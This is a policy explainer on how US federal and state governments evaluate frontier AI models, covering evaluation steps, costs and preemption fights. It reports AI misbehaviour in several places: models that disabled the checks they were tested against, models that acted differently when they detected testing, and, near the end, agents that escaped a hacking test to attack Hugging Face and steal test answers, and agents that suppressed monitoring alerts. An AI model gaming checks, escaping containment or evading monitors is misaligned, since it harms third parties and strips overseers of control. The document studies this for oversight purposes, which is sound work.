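# State and federal capacity to evaluate frontier AI models: staff, computing power and budgets

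## What it means for a government to evaluate a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California's and New York's laws on frontier models cover any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Governments want to know what these models can do, chiefly because the skills that help a programmer or a chemist can also help someone break into a power company or make a poison. In the United States, the federal government and several states all claim a role in evaluating the models, and their budgets for it differ widely. People who agree that the models should be tested disagree about whether one federal centre, the states, or outside evaluators paid by the developers should do it.

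The federal centre already exists within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, the name used in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The newest name is part of a wider switch from "AI" to "SI", which Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, traced to the president and technology executives. Federal documents since then often use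 "SI" where older ones use "AI".

CAISSI evaluates models with their developers' consent. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has tested frontier models since November 2023 and has written at length about its methods.

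### Three kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In July 2026 the American and British centres published a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One of its measures was ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model is given a software flaw and must turn it into a working attack.

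Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. The AI Security Institute released RealityTest in June 2026 to check whether an AI system says it is an AI when a user asks. The test covers five languages, in text and speech. The system is plainly able to answer truthfully, so the test measures its behaviour rather than its ability.

Developers add safeguards to stop users from getting harmful help, and testers measure these safeguards by trying to get past them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain malicious requests, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

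A single set of questions can test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, in partnership with CAISSI. Scale ran about 30 models on it and told FedScoop that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. It also found that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

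### One test from start to finish

A government office might want to know whether a new model would help a small criminal gang with little technical training break into a hospital's computers.

A government's evaluation of a frontier model begins with identifying a threat. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this stage as risk modelling, which means tracing the path from something a model can do to harm in the world. The rest of the evaluation depends on which threat is chosen. If the worry is an unskilled gang, the test questions should resemble those unskilled people would ask, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with such users. An office worried about a hostile state's hackers would need a different test.

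The office must then build the tasks. It cannot have a model attack a real hospital's computers, so it builds a substitute, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. This is easy to score because the model either finds the text or does not. Chemistry and biology are harder because experts must write open-ended questions and a marking guide for each. For those subjects, UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each and had people with doctorates or similar experience answer them. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Evaluators need such baselines to judge whether a model's score of 50%, for example, is alarming.

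Ready-made public tests take less effort, but they become less useful over time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that developers may have trained a model on the questions, which inflates its score. It also warns that a test can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they all do very well.

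Next the office needs access to the model. With API access, it uses the model over the internet, on the developer's computers, and pays by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, but the tester must own or rent the hardware to run it. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. CAISI has agreements for testing before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.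 The office must also settle whether it gets the model with its safeguards on or off, because if the model refuses half the tasks in a test of hacking skill, the result mostly reflects those refusals rather than its skill.

The next step, elicitation, is the easiest to skimp on. It means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. The tester might tell the model to break the job into parts, let it make several attempts and keep the best, or put it inside a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. An office that only types in questions and records the answers may therefore report much weaker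 abilities than a gang will get from the same model a month later. A legislator may have trouble telling that office's report from a more careful one.

Testers will also overstate what the model can do if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The International Network suggests, as a rough starting point, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

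The office then runs the test, starting with a small batch to catch faults before it uses much computing power. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one attempt is a poor guide. For its trends report, UK AISI usually repeated each task ten times for each model. Another AI model often marks the open-ended answers against the experts' guide, and people check a sample of its marking.

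The scores still can't be trusted until someone has read the transcripts, which record everything the model received, wrote and did. Models have found answers online or disabled the check they were supposed to pass. A low score may be just as misleading if the model misread an instruction or refused without saying so. Some models also show signs of detecting that they are being tested, and may act differently as a result. Software can scan thousands of transcripts for these problems, but people have to confirm that its results are right.

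The last step is the report. CAISSI's draft guidance of January 2026, which NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, treats analysis and reporting as a separate stage of the work. A useful report gives the model's version, the settings and the margin of error, and leaves out details that would help an attacker. Even a useful report does not fully answer the question about the hospital. The office would also need an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. Methods for these studies are still unsettled, and CAISSI released a first draft of its advice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November.

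How long an evaluation takes depends on how sure the office wants to be. In its first year, UK AISI outlined a tiered system, which it described as an ideal it was still working towards. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one to two weeks of manual work, and a very worrying one could lead to several weeks of expert attacks and human studies. These times assume that the tasks and the team already exist.

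### Testing, reporting and outside evaluators

Of the ways a government can learn about a model, running its own tests is the most demanding, because it must pay for the experts, the access and any hardware. But the government can then choose the questions, have them answered by people with no stake in selling the model, and draw on secret information about threats. However, UK AISI considered the science not mature enough for an independent test to certify that a system is safe.

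A government can instead make the developer report on its own work, and the two best-known state laws mostly do this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53), signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December, uses the same thresholds and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Under such laws the company pays for the testing and the state pays for staff to read the reports. The worry is that companies will "grade their own homework", a phrase CSIS quotes from supporters of outside testing such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. To dispute a company's result, a state would need staff who could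 run the test themselves.

Finally, a government can rely on a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government. Who pays depends on who hires the evaluator. Illinois lawmakers approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires frontier developers to use one. Legislators removed similar clauses from the California and New York bills, and developers there need only disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator.

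These arrangements mix in practice. For DualChem, the government chose chemistry as the subject and a private company wrote the test. But the disputed cost depends on which arrangement a government must pay for. A state that collects reports needs a few people who can understand them, while a state that wants to repeat the developers' tests needs something close to a laboratory. Multiplying the cost of a laboratory by fifty is therefore a poor way to estimate what states would spend on collecting reports.

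### Costs, and who controls the money

In economic terms, an office's fixed cost is what it must spend before it can run its first test, and its marginal cost is the added cost of each further test or each further user of the results.

How much a single testing centre saves depends on whether tests cost more to build or to run, and on whether separate offices would divide the work or repeat it. In a hypothetical case with ten models, a test costs $1 million to build and $10,000 to run on each model. One office can do the whole job for $1.1 million. Five offices that each build their own test and run it on two models spend $5.1 million, nearly all of it on building the same thing five times. If the test instead costs $10,000 to build and $1 million to run on each model, one office spends $10.01 million and five offices dividing the models spend $10.05 million. In this second case, separate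 offices waste a large amount only if all five test all ten models, for a total of about $50 million. In either case, sending a finished report to one more government costs almost nothing, provided the developer and the tester allow it.

Federal law can displace state law under the doctrine of preemption, so it determines whether the states have a role. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. CSIS notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would override state AI laws it regards as cumbersome. A federal law could end the states' duties in this field without giving any federal body the means to take them over.

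That gap is possible because Congress handles permission and money separately. An authorization permits Congress to fund something later, and an appropriation provides the money. If a bill authorizes $50 million a year for a testing centre, the centre can spend only what Congress later appropriates, which may be less than that or nothing. When the centre became CAISI in 2025, Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of its mission. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

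The case for central testing therefore depends on whether it is cheaper for one federal centre to test frontier models than for several governments or evaluators to do so, and whether it is more effective, meaning that it finds more dangers early enough for someone to act. Central testing could be better on one of these measures and worse on the other.

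## The case for one federal evaluator

The argument for leaving testing to the federal government has five premises. A frontier model is the same product in every state. Much of the cost of a good test is in building it, so the country should pay for that only once. Few people can do the work. Judging the gravest risks requires secret knowledge of weapons and cyber operations. And a developer can host one tester more easily than many. Advocates tend to rely on two or three of these premises at a time, and most are concerned mainly with who writes the rules rather than who runs the tests.

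### One model, tested once

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made the fullest case that frontier models are a national matter when he testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) contrasts state rules on AI training with a California law, which the Supreme Court let stand in 2023, against selling pork from pigs kept in certain conditions. Frazier argued that producers in other states could live with the pork law because it did not alter the product itself. A AI developer, however, cannot afford 50 training runs of several months each, so whatever one state demands of the training will shape the model that everyone else gets. He also pointed to biological weapons, where defences have not improved as fast as AI has made attacks easier. He concluded that frontier models fall "squarely and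 exclusively" under national authority, and that states do not gain authority over them merely because Congress has failed to act.

The point about 50 training runs applies to rules that change how a developer makes a model, but not to tests, since 50 offices could test the same model without the developer training another. Still, a test result from one state applies in the others. If a model can help an unskilled gang break into a hospital in Ohio, it can almost certainly do so in Oregon, so a second test mostly checks the first.

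Tests lose their value over time, and separate offices would each have to pay for replacements, so paying once for the tests saves more than a single round of testing would suggest. Having fewer offices also helps keep the tests secret. The UK AI Security Institute kept its chemistry and biology questions private, and each additional office with a copy of such a set is another place it can leak from.

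A finished test is a set of files and instructions, so a central office could write it and let a few trusted states run it. This would save most of the building cost without requiring the central office to run every test. The fixed cost is therefore a much stronger reason to have one builder than to have one tester. Advocates who appeal to economies of scale are usually referring to something other than testing. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) attribute these economies to the models, which cost a great deal to develop and little to serve to each additional customer. That is a reason to treat model development as one national market, but it does not show what a test costs.

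### Scarce experts, secret knowledge and early access

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the country may need serious regulation. The federal government would have to carry it out, because it has far more money and expertise than any state, and because only it can realistically be trusted with complex national security work. An agency can't acquire the necessary skill in days or even months, so he concludes that the government should start building it now, before anyone knows exactly what it will be for.

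This is mainly an argument about time. If Bullock is right that the federal government will have to act in an emergency, a good California office would be gaining experience that federal officials will need. He also doubts that states could catch up, because he thinks Illinois, even at its best, has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to regulate companies across state lines.

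Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly expect federal agencies to find it "far easier" than states to attract people who can evaluate AI. Neither they nor Bullock gives hiring figures to support this, and Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the United States was far from matching the technical capacity of the UK AI Security Institute. The scarcity of experts is a good reason to put them together, but it doesn't settle whether they should work for a federal agency, a private evaluator or an office that several states share.

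The argument that testing requires secret knowledge is harder to rebut. If a model gives a long reply about making a nerve agent, a tester can judge how dangerous it is only by knowing which details real weapon makers struggle with, and a list of those details would itself be dangerous. The same goes for cyberattacks, where the government may know of flaws and methods it has not made public. Federal agencies hold this knowledge and decide who may see it, so a state could hire an excellent chemist who still could not tell which of two alarming replies was the more dangerous.

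This premise is strong only for a limited set of risks. Checking whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, for example, doesn't require a security clearance. The premise also implies a role for more than one federal office. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme to evaluate models' offensive cyber capabilities before release, and Bullock notes that it put the National Security Agency in charge. NIST describes the evaluations that CAISSI leads as unclassified. "One federal evaluator" would in practice mean at least two agencies, and its success would depend on how well they shared information.

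The last premise concerns access to models before release. A developer that lets an outsider test an unreleased model has to set up accounts, often provide a version without the usual safeguards, guard against theft, and find engineers to answer questions when a run fails. It must repeat much of this work for each new tester. Five leading developers have already agreed to do it for the federal centre, but they seem unlikely to volunteer to do it for a dozen states as well. The argument is much weaker once the model is on sale, because any state can then test it without the developer's help.

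Early access matters most if someone can act on the test results. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that the government was apparently taken by surprise and had to use powers that Congress had designed for other things, though he leaves open whether the decision was wise. A federal tester working under a statute written for the purpose could at least have given officials a warning and a procedure. No state has comparable power over a model's release nationwide.

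### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Congress has often had to decide how to divide work between the federal government and the states. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of such decisions, from aviation to genetically modified food, and found three main reasons for overriding state law.

The most common argument for a single federal evaluator was uniformity. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that were flying under separate rules. In the 1960s, carmakers began asking for national emissions standards when New York and Pennsylvania seemed likely to follow California in setting their own.

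At other times Congress acted to restrain a single state. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. It took more than one outlier state to prompt Congress to act. Most experts also thought the labels were unjustified, and about half the states had similar proposals pending.

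Federal expertise is the reason most relevant to the case for central testing. Thousands of scientists work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Few state agencies could match this staffing. Fu and Phillips-Robins think AI requires similar expertise in two areas, the development of general-purpose models and the extreme risks they pose.

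The parallel with the FDA is good evidence that complicated technologies need a strong central body to judge them, but weaker evidence that this body should do the testing. Drug companies run and pay for most of the trials that the FDA judges. A federal AI centre modelled on the FDA would need staff who could spot a bad evaluation, but others would do most of the evaluating.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, a common criticism of both the FDA and the nuclear commission. They found that Congress rarely overrides state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, and rarely takes over a whole field. In September 2025, they saw no urgent conflict between state laws on model development. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, but Bullock describes their transparency requirements as substantially identical,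 so developers do not yet face three incompatible sets of demands.

### Federal testing does not require silent states

Several prominent people think Washington should test frontier models but reject the claim that states should make no rules about them. These positions are consistent, although support for federal testing often comes with opposition to state rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress in 2025 to give the federal centre more resources. He called the 2026 proposal to override state laws a "generational mistake", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock wants a much stronger federal centre and thinks the same proposal would do more harm than good as written. In a law review article on the failed moratorium, Hung (2026) argues for a system in which the federal government and the states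 cooperate.

The federal centre could evaluate models while each state decided what to do about the results. One state could ban hospitals from using any model that the centre had found easy to hijack, and another could read the same report and do nothing. The five premises concern the cost and quality of measurement, not how much risk a state should accept.

According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. On that reading, Congress could not displace the states just by funding a testing centre, however good, because that would regulate no company. It would also have to add some rule for developers.

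A serious argument for a single evaluator is that state testing offices could reach conflicting conclusions about the same model. Suppose New York and Texas both have rules about models that are dangerous in the hands of hackers, and each has its own testing office. New York's testers give a model good tools and many attempts at each task, while the Texas testers ask each question only once. New York reports a serious danger and Texas reports none. A developer that sells the same model in both states must then address New York's findings everywhere or leave a large market. In a draft federal statute, the policy analyst Dean Ball makes the related complaint that a patchwork of state and local rules on training, evaluation and release "fragments safety practices".

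The reply is right that conflicting findings are likely. Results depend heavily on how evaluators elicit a model's capabilities, so two competent offices could easily disagree. That is a reason to have a common evaluator, or at least a common method, but states could adopt either while keeping their own laws. Overriding those laws would not by itself produce a common finding, because if the federal government did no testing, each developer would supply its own results.

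### The attempts to override state law

The first large attempt to block state AI laws would have put essentially no federal policy in their place, so it would not have helped improve testing. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI for ten years. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters tried to save the ban by cutting the term to five years, exempting laws that apply to all technologies alike, and making the ban a condition of new federal broadband money. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

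Republicans in Congress tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded in December that the bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

The president then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered inconsistent with federal policy. States with "onerous" laws could also lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The order puts pressure on states, but the administration needs a court or Congress to overturn their laws.

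#### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the proposal that comes closest to the case for a central evaluator. Four other members, from both parties, supported it. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, made the familiar argument for uniformity, warning of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

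The draft would turn the federal centre, then still called CAISI, into a regulator that could issue binding rules and license outside auditors. FedScoop noted that the centre had no formal authorization from Congress, so its existence depended on the executive branch. The draft would write it into law, move it out of NIST, and authorize $100 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supported the draft, said he was separately seeking more money for the centre through the 2027 appropriations.

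In return, states would lose for three years the power to make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still make and enforce laws that apply to everyone, and laws on how people use a model once it is on the market. The definition of development includes a developer's work in "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment", whether a model meets the relevant safety or capability thresholds, so a state could not require developers to run a certain test before release.

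A state might get round this by banning the sale of any model that failed the state's own test. Bullock thinks courts would probably recognize such a ban as a workaround. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to regulate. But a state that bought API access and tested a released model at its own expense would not be ordering the developer to do anything, and the draft does not appear to prevent such testing. The draft would have left states free to learn about models but taken away much of their power to act on what they learned.

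Trahan's office described the change in gentler terms, saying that the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

#### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, *US HR9925* (2026), it would override state laws that put new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over consumer and child protection. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER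 Act Section by Section* (2026). This would replace the improvised use of export controls with a defined procedure, including a hearing at which the government would have to justify its order.

The narrower scope addresses part of Bullock's objection to the June draft, since he had argued in 2025 that Congress should override only the kinds of state law it was replacing. But the new bill dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while the market in outside audits meant to take over would need years to develop. During those years, the country could have neither the state rules nor a working federal substitute, which is a problem for anyone who favours central oversight on the grounds that it would work better.

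Anthropic's position shifted, or at least became less clear, over the same months. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in June the company asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough"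 and promised to rewrite it.

#### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's text has no standing unless a member of Congress introduces it. The December 2025 executive order does not depend on who controls Congress, so the elections did not affect it.

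Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that the president, whose administration prefers light regulation, can still veto any bill. A repeat of the 2025 moratorium therefore looks unlikely, but the president could well veto a Democratic bill that regulated developers heavily and left every state law in place. A compromise would probably resemble the Obernolte–Trahan bills, with some federal oversight in exchange for some limits on the states. Congress could also fund the testing centre through the ordinary budget, which would require no decision about state law.

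## The case for keeping oversight capacity in the states

Most opponents of preemption are defending the right of states to make and enforce rules. Few want fifty state testing laboratories, and some would gladly leave national security to the federal government. Their arguments also help the case for state capacity, meaning staff who understand AI models well enough to oversee the companies that build them. But that case must also show that states need expertise as well as legal authority, since a state can have every legal power it wants and still employ nobody who can tell a good safety report from a bad one.

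### States acted while Congress did not

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began, and he sees no reason to expect it to do better with AI. The Great American AI Act did not reassure him, because its response to job losses was to fund a study.

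In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a piece for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Alvarez (2025) says that state legislators went ahead with their own AI laws after watching federal privacy bills fail and learning that delay in Washington often means no protection at all. Alvarez adds that companies now complaining about a patchwork of state laws often opposed the privacy bills that would have given them a single national rule.

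This argument is a good reason not to override state laws before a federal one exists, but it is less useful as a forecast. Alvarez warns against reading the Senate's 99–1 vote as a sign that nearly all senators support state AI laws, and attributes the moratorium's defeat to bad drafting and the procedural rules for budget bills. If the new Congress did pass a strong federal law, this argument would be much weaker, and the case for state offices would need other support.

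### More than one overseer

Weinberg thinks states should keep a role even if Congress suddenly became much more effective, because AI is too big and moves too fast for one body. He argues that independent bodies working in parallel will address issues that a single regulator would not. Alvarez shows how state approaches vary. Utah lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while it monitors the results, whereas Colorado and California have passed broader accountability laws. The same reasoning applies to testing, where several independent testers should find more flaws than one, provided they don't all look in the same places.

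Another argument for state oversight is that it is more independent of the president. A president can replace the head of a federal agency or tell it to drop a subject, but cannot dismiss a state attorney general. The federal testing centre also has no statute of its own to protect it. Alan Shark of George Mason University argues in Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* that accountability is usually quickest at the local level, because state attorneys general can investigate and state courts can order remedies. If preemption removed those options, residents would often have to turn to a federal agency with few staff and other priorities.

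In 2026, Republican attorneys general acted against OpenAI even though the administration had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. All 15 attorneys general who wrote to the company in August about a hacking incident were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. So were seven of the eight who sued it in October, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Democrats in New York and California also pursued the company. No administration could have stopped all of these actions by pressuring one office.

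The eight October suits were not fully independent of one another, though. The states filed on the same day with much the same allegations, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) described the filings as a coordinated effort. Coordination puts more pressure on a company and probably saves money, but eight offices that share a theory will find less than eight that each develop their own.

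### The pull of a large market

Alvarez cites car emissions standards as a precedent for state leverage. California set stricter standards under authority that the Clean Air Act had preserved for states, and more than a dozen other states adopted them. The effect could be stronger with frontier models, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. Kevin Frazier treats this as the reason no single state should have such power. Defenders of state authority can see it as an advantage, because one competent office in California could protect people in states that have no office. As for the burden on developers, Weinberg replies that laws such as California's S.B. 53 apply to a few of the best-funded companies in the world, for which the cost of compliance is a "rounding error".

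A state's authority can extend to a developer based elsewhere. OpenAI's companies are registered in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, but Florida claims jurisdiction over them because ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. California has additional leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement that Attorney General Rob Bonta signed with the company when it restructured in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing a Politico article, reports that the agreement included security commitments.

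The car precedent also shows that a large market gives a state leverage only as long as federal law lets the state use it. California's standards needed a federal waiver, and Alvarez notes that they had this backing only "until recently".

### Reading a report without running the test

The cheapest useful capacity is a handful of people who can read a developer's safety report critically. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and concludes that the risk is low. A lawyer with no training in the subject would probably accept the figure. A reader with experience of evaluations would ask how many attempts the model had at each task, what tools it could use, and whether its safeguards were on. If it had one attempt at each task, no tools and its safeguards on, the 12% is very weak evidence of what a determined gang could do with the model. The reader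 can work this out without a copy of the model or any computing power.

An office like this costs a few salaries, far less than a laboratory. States could also share some of the work. Shark suggests common definitions and documents, such as standard audit reports, so that a company could prepare its evidence once for every state. In *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?*, Lenhart (2025), a former technology adviser in the White House and the House of Representatives, proposes a joint association to conduct research, publish common frameworks and represent the states in international standards bodies. The paper leaves open who would pay for it.

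Lenhart and Weinberg both concede much of the case for federal oversight. Lenhart thinks audits and risk assessments work better as federal requirements, and proposes the association because Congress has not acted. Weinberg wants Congress to set minimum rules on existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and would let states go further. Frontier evaluations matter most for these risks. Neither suggests that a state should judge alone whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

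### What attorneys general have done without testers

State enforcement against AI companies grew quickly in 2026. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, which runs an AI character chat service, was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On 12 June, New York served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, called it the broadest state investigation of an AI company so far. The eight October suits followed, then California's on 16 November.

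#### Florida's evidence

The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office cites tests run by other people but none run by the state. Florida's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and plead everything else "upon information and belief". Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as teenagers and received detailed plans for drug use and self-injury after a cursory warning. A journalist at *Mother Jones* pretended to plan a mass shooting. *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The lawyers also drew on academic studies, private lawsuits, former employees and OpenAI's own papers.

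That was enough for a detailed complaint because consumer protection law largely concerns whether what a company sells matches what it tells its customers. Florida could compare OpenAI's advertisements for a safe family product with records of the product's responses to teenagers. The approach has worked before. Newsroom America reported that the states won $942 million from Meta under the same kind of law.

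This evidence leaves important things unproved. A few researchers posing as teenagers can show that ChatGPT sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often real teenagers receive it. Several of the deaths in the complaint involved users of an older model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time Florida sued. Someone would have had to test the newer model to know whether it was any safer. Florida could have tested it without OpenAI's permission, since the state's own lawyers observed that a free account was enough to get advice on weapons. A small team running a few hundred conversations would have strengthened the case at little expense. To prove that OpenAI made the chatbot flattering on purpose, however, the state would need internal records.

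#### The Hugging Face hack

States are at a much greater disadvantage when the danger comes from a model that is not for sale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running on experimental models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards removed. The agents escaped the test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

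The 15 Republican attorneys general responded on 3 August with a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), that relied on news reports and the two companies' own accounts. They told OpenAI to keep its records, including everything about how it makes evaluations safe, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop all internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The request is understandable after such an incident, but such tests are also how people learn what a model can do to a hospital or a power company. Staff who knew the field might have asked for a better-isolated test environment first. Someone would still have to judge whether OpenAI had shown that it could resume the tests responsibly.

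California got further, with an investigation and subpoenas. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to the state's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California obtained that figure through its legal powers alone. But the complaint also says that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted summaries. California therefore has a count of the incidents but doesn't know how serious most of them were, or whether OpenAI's new safeguards would prevent another.

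Bonta also relied on what OpenAI had published about itself, including a report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. If states build their cases from voluntary disclosures, a developer's lawyers may advise it to disclose less, which is one reason to make reporting compulsory.

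#### Remedies that need a test

The eight October suits are mainly about harm to young users, but *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also cite the rogue agents, and that Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A state can't establish a claim like that from chat logs and advertisements.

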